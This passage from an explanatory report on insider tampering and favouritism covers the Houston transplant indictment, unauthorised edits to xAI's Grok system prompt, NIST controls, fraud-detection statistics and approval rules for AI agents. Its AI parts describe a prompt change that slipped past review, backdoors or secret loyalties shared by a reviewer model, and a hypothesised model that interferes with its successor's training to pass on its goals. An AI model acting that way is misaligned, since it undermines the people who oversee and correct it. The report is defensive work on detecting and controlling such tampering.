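The Houston case concerns alleged harm to a few patients, the opposite of a favour. A hospital can limit which donor organs it would accept for each patient on the waiting list, for example by the donor's age or weight. The national matching system then skips the patient whenever an organ falls outside those limits.

Prosecutors allege that John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who was the surgical director for liver transplantation at Memorial Hermann's Texas Medical Center, made false statements in patients' records that left them unable to receive liver offers even though they were on the active waiting list. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*, the patients, their families and other members of the care team did not know. The indictment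 covers five patients from March 2023 to March 2024. According to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*, three of them died and two received livers at other hospitals. One of the three who died had been ineligible for offers for about 149 days.

Bynon's lawyer rejects the charges and says everything Bynon did was lawful and in good faith. In a motion to dismiss, Bynon acknowledged changing the criteria for the five patients. He said they were too ill for a transplant and that he kept them on the active list until their health improved. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) reports that he considers the changes consistent with guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic. The indictment gives no motive. The case was still open on August 18, 2026, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*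 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that he was due back in federal court that Thursday.

Nobody has alleged that Bynon wanted to help another patient, but the same kind of change could be used to do so. An organ that one patient can't receive goes to someone else, so a corrupt doctor could help a favoured patient by making the people ahead of them ineligible, without falsifying the favoured patient's own record.

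Whatever a jury decides about Bynon's intentions, a second clinician could have reviewed each change, and the hospital could have told the patients. A program could also compare every active patient's criteria with the past year's donated organs and alert the care team if no organ would have qualified. This check would also catch typing errors, because it doesn't depend on motive.

The alleged changes affected five people, but Memorial Hermann closed its entire liver and kidney transplant programme after the accusations became public in April 2024 and took a year to reopen it. In February 2025 the national transplant network declared the hospital a member not in good standing, the network's most severe sanction.

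### xAI: changes to Grok's instructions

A company that runs a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Editing these instructions takes minutes and requires no training run, so the system prompt is one of the easiest parts of an AI system to tamper with.

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok saw in its displayed reasoning that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and that the company had reversed the change. This is close to targeted favouritism, because the instruction protected two named people, one of whom owned the company. By Babuschkin's account, neither of them had to ask for it. An employee may arrange a favour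 to please the boss without being told to, so investigators can't rule out favouritism just because they find no request from the beneficiary.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. It did not name the person.

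The company said it would make Grok's system prompts public on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

Blocking unreviewed prompt changes is the most important of xAI's measures, because the company already had a review process and somebody got past it. A server that rejects unreviewed prompts is a much stronger control than a policy that requires review. Publishing prompts helps outsiders spot an instruction that names a person, provided the published prompt is the one in use, but it can't reveal favouritism that a model learned in training. A monitoring team is likely to notice answers about South Africa under a post about baseball, but not a slightly generous summary of one company's loan application.

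### Matching controls to the ways in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (revision 5, 2020). Many of these controls would make tampering at the invented lender harder, although the catalogue was not written to address favouritism.

| What an insider might do | Control | NIST reference |
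|---|---|---|
| Raise an applicant's income | Whoever enters a figure can't also verify it | AC-5, separation of duties |
| Replace the model or edit the prompt | A second person approves the exact version, and servers reject any other | CM-5(4), dual authorization; SI-7, integrity checks |
| Lower the threshold for an afternoon | A second person approves the change, and the system records it | CM-5(4); CM-3, change control |
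| Approve a friend by override | A second manager approves it | AC-3(2), dual authorization |
| Use access left over from an old job | Staff have only the access their current work requires | AC-6, least privilege |
| Use a colleague's login | Every person has their own authenticated account | IA-2, identification and authentication |
| Delete the evidence | Deleting a log requires a second person | AU-9(5), dual authorization |

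**Separation of duties** divides a task so that no one person controls all of it. NIST recommends, for example, that the people who manage access to a system not also manage its audit functions. The Hot Lotto fraud shows the danger of combining such roles.

**Two-person approval** works only if the second person approves the change itself, not a description of it. If an engineer asks a colleague to approve "minor wording fixes" to a prompt, the colleague should see every altered line, and the system should install exactly the version they approved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve an AI model before it goes into use, and that an independent check confirm the deployed model is the one they authorised. The records should also include the testing done and the model's intended behaviour.

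The lender should choose the second approver for each override at random. Suppose one of its 20 managers tries to arrange all twelve favours, and each of the other 19 has a 20% chance of recognising an improper request. The chance that all twelve get through is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so the chance of stopping at least one is about 93%. If one of the 19 is an accomplice, this falls only to 92%, because few requests would reach that person. But if the corrupt manager can choose who approves the requests, the accomplice will approve all twelve. Random choice does little good if approvers barely read the files. If they recognise only one improper request in 20, the chance of stopping at least one is 46%.

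**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their work requires. If 40 employees can edit the exception list and only three need to, removing the other 37 employees' access leaves fewer possible culprits and fewer accounts that someone could steal to edit the list. Least privilege doesn't stop people whose job gives them the opportunity, such as Gerrit G.

**Registers of overrides and exceptions** give reviewers a record to check. A useful entry names the beneficiary, the person who asked, the person who approved, the rule that would otherwise apply and the evidence for departing from it. Each exception should also have an expiry date, so that a forgotten or improper one ends unless someone justifies it again. The lender needs to compare the register with its actual decisions, because a culprit has no reason to register a favour if nobody looks for missing entries. A tamper-evident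 log makes that comparison more reliable.

**Job rotation** gives an employee's work to someone else, and mandatory holidays do the same for a week or two. A lending manager who has been approving one broker's weak applications will find it difficult to continue while a colleague handles them. An employee who refuses to take holiday may just be conscientious, but the lender should still make sure someone else sees their files.

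**Conflict-of-interest declarations** require staff to list relatives, outside jobs and shareholdings, so that the system can send related applications to someone else. A corrupt employee may leave out the cousin they plan to help, but link analysis can help find the omission, and a false statement can be easier to prove than a corrupt motive.

### How insider fraud comes to light

The controls above give people chances to notice problems, but those people also need a safe way to report them. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), shows how important this is. It covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud (fraud by people against the organisation they work for) that fraud examiners in 143 countries and territories investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

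| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

The median across all cases was 12 months. In banking and financial services it was 8 months, and tips uncovered 40% of the frauds.

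Automated monitoring found only 3% of the frauds, although 49% of the victim organisations had some proactive data monitoring or analysis in place. In a separate survey, 82% of organisations said they used at least one data-analysis technique against fraud (ACFE, *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 2026). The 3% figure may understate the value of monitoring, which may prompt an internal audit that is then recorded as the means of detection, and may deter people who know about it. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect software to replace employees who report suspected fraud.

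Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. Customers rarely complain about favouritism, so the lender depends more on its own staff, who can report only what they can see. In Houston, according to the indictment, other members of the care team did not know about the changes, so a hotline alone would not have helped them. An override register that several colleagues regularly read lets them see changes they could report.

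The channel also has to bypass the person under suspicion. Whistleblowers who report internally without using a formal channel most often go to their direct supervisor, who may be the culprit. A lender could offer a web form that goes to the board's audit committee, allow anonymous reports, and forbid retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. Staff should also know how to contact the regulator, in case the board is involved.

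Organisations with a hotline found fraud after a median of 12 months, and those without one took 17. The median was 8 months with job rotation or mandatory holidays and 12 without, and 8 months with surprise audits and 16 without. These comparisons don't show that the controls caused the differences. Larger organisations, for example, are far more likely to have a hotline, and they differ from small ones in many other ways.

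ACFE's report appears to considerably overstate the link between fraud awareness training and employee tips. ACFE says that employees who had received the training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that led to detection, because 71% of employee whistleblowers came from organisations that provided it. But 67% of all the victim organisations provided such training, so most whistleblowers would have come from those organisations even if it had no effect. After adjusting for this, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely to submit such a tip.

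These figures describe only fraud that somebody detected. A case was included only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Each examiner also described only the largest case they had investigated in the period. A fraud that nobody finds has no detection date, so the typical insider fraud may last much longer than 12 months.

Targeted favouritism may be even harder to find than these cases. About 90% of them involved the theft or misuse of the employer's assets, where missing money or goods can alert the employer, but an improper loan that the borrower repays leaves nothing missing. The survey also excludes favours that an operator's management orders for the organisation's benefit, because the organisation is not the victim.

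### Collusion and senior executives

NIST describes separation of duties as a protection against abuse without collusion. This limitation is serious because 49% of the frauds in the ACFE report involved at least two people. The accomplices were most often other employees (48%), followed by vendors (29%) and customers (11%).

Frauds with three or more perpetrators caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. But the median time to detection was 12 months for both. Accomplices can help each other get past controls, but each one might also talk, quarrel or make a mistake. These effects may roughly cancel out, although the comparison leaves out groups that were never caught.

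The lender can make collusion harder by choosing the second approver from another department, rotating approvers and checking which pairs approve each other's requests unusually often. In Rotterdam, the people who paid Gerrit G. worked outside customs, so they would have had to recruit another officer to give a second approval.

Senior executives are harder to control because they can pressure the approver. If a chief executive asks a junior risk manager to countersign a loan for a business partner, the second signature is not an independent decision. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They also warn that junior engineers can be dangerous because they work directly with the training data and the model.

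Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees. Organisations dismissed 52% of these owners and executives, compared with 75% of the employees, and 12% of the owners and executives received no internal punishment.

Executives rarely need to edit thresholds or customer records themselves, so the lender can remove that access. Their requests should go into the same register as everyone else's, and someone who reports to the board should review them. These controls still fail if the board wants the favour. Only people outside the organisation, such as a regulator with its own copy of the log hashes, can then provide an independent check.

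### Vendors and AI developers

An outside vendor's staff may be able to change the lender's model without going through the lender's controls. The lender can require named accounts, grant access only for a particular task and refuse any update its own staff have not approved. NIST's control PS-7 extends an organisation's personnel security requirements to outside providers. But if the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the lender can't block a change directly. It has to rely on a contract that requires notice of every change and lets an independent auditor check the vendor's approval records.

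Many lenders will rent a language model from an AI developer whose controls have gaps. Banerjee and Aarne consider the defences against tampering with AI models significantly underdeveloped. They note that developers have a security framework for preventing model theft, but no equivalent for preventing secret changes to models.

Some gaps in insider controls are technical. A company can check a finished model against an approved fingerprint, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to check against. Recording every training step would probably require too much storage. Other gaps come from focusing on outsiders. Companies know that outsiders try to poison public web pages, but they may pay less attention to the private datasets used later in training, which mainly insiders can alter.

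The law may also be a weaker deterrent than it appears. According to Banerjee and Aarne, American prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against an employee who corrupted a model without a foreign government's involvement, but no court seems to have decided whether the Act covers someone who used access they were entitled to. A company can reduce this uncertainty by stating clearly in employment contracts and access rules what staff may change.

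Banerjee and Aarne recommend stronger insider threat programmes, which combine access records, staff training and investigations. They also suggest planting known malicious samples in the training data to check that the filters still catch them. If a sample gets through, someone may have weakened the filter. The lender could similarly ask a trusted employee to request an improper override occasionally and see whether the second approver refuses.

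### AI agents with permission to make changes

An AI agent that writes code or manages servers may have permission to edit a prompt, a threshold or an exception list. NIST's definition of least privilege covers processes acting on behalf of users, so the principle applies to agents too. An agent that writes tests for the lender's website does not need to edit the loan model's settings.

Agents can undermine two-person approval. If one engineer runs both the agent that proposes a change and the agent that approves it, the record shows two approvals, but one person controlled both. The lender should give every agent its own account, record who started it, and require approval from someone other than the person directing the work.

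Having a second AI model review the change is a useful extra check, but the reviewer should not be a copy of the model that wrote the change, because both would then have any backdoor or secret loyalty.

An agent might also tamper on its own initiative. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model with unintended goals that interferes with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They judged that current models probably could not do this but might be able to soon. As AI companies use their models for more of their own research, those models will have more opportunities to interfere. The same approval rules help here because they restrict what an account can do, whether a person or a model is using it.

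Agents can propose changes faster than people can review them. If they propose 2,000 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, the lender would need about 21 full-time reviewers, who would probably start approving changes without reading them. The lender could require human approval only for changes to the model, prompt, threshold, exception list and logs, and use automated tests for the rest. It would also have to prevent agents from changing those protected parts indirectly, for example by editing a program that rewrites applicants' incomes before they reach the model.

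### Costs and delay

If a second manager spends ten minutes on each of the lender's 8,000 overrides a year, the added workload is modest, at about 1,330 hours, or roughly three-quarters of one full-time job. Applicants may have to wait longer for a decision, but most can probably tolerate a delay of a few hours.

The drawbacks of insider controls can be much greater at AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the measures they propose slow developers down enough to discourage adoption, and they call for research into making them easier to use. Dividing knowledge between teams to prevent any insider from understanding the whole data-filtering process can lead to worse filters, and it concentrates power in the few people who still know how everything fits together.

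Small organisations may not have enough people to divide the work. Of the victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 24% had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. A lender with five employees can't rotate managers between departments, but it could pay an outside accountant to review every override each month and make unannounced visits.

Some changes are too urgent to wait for a second approval. A hospital may need to change a patient's criteria in the middle of the night, and a bank under attack may need to tighten its fraud filter within minutes. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of delay before requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. An emergency procedure can let one person act at once, while the system automatically notifies others and cancels the change unless a second person confirms it within a set time.

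The time limit should reflect how quickly harm could occur. One of the Houston patients needed an urgent transplant and, according to the indictment, died two days after Bynon entered false criteria. A review at the end of the week would have come too late. The emergency procedure should cover changes that tighten a rule as well as those that relax it. At a transplant centre, a stricter criterion for one patient can send a liver to another, although a lender worried about improper approvals might let staff tighten rules freely.
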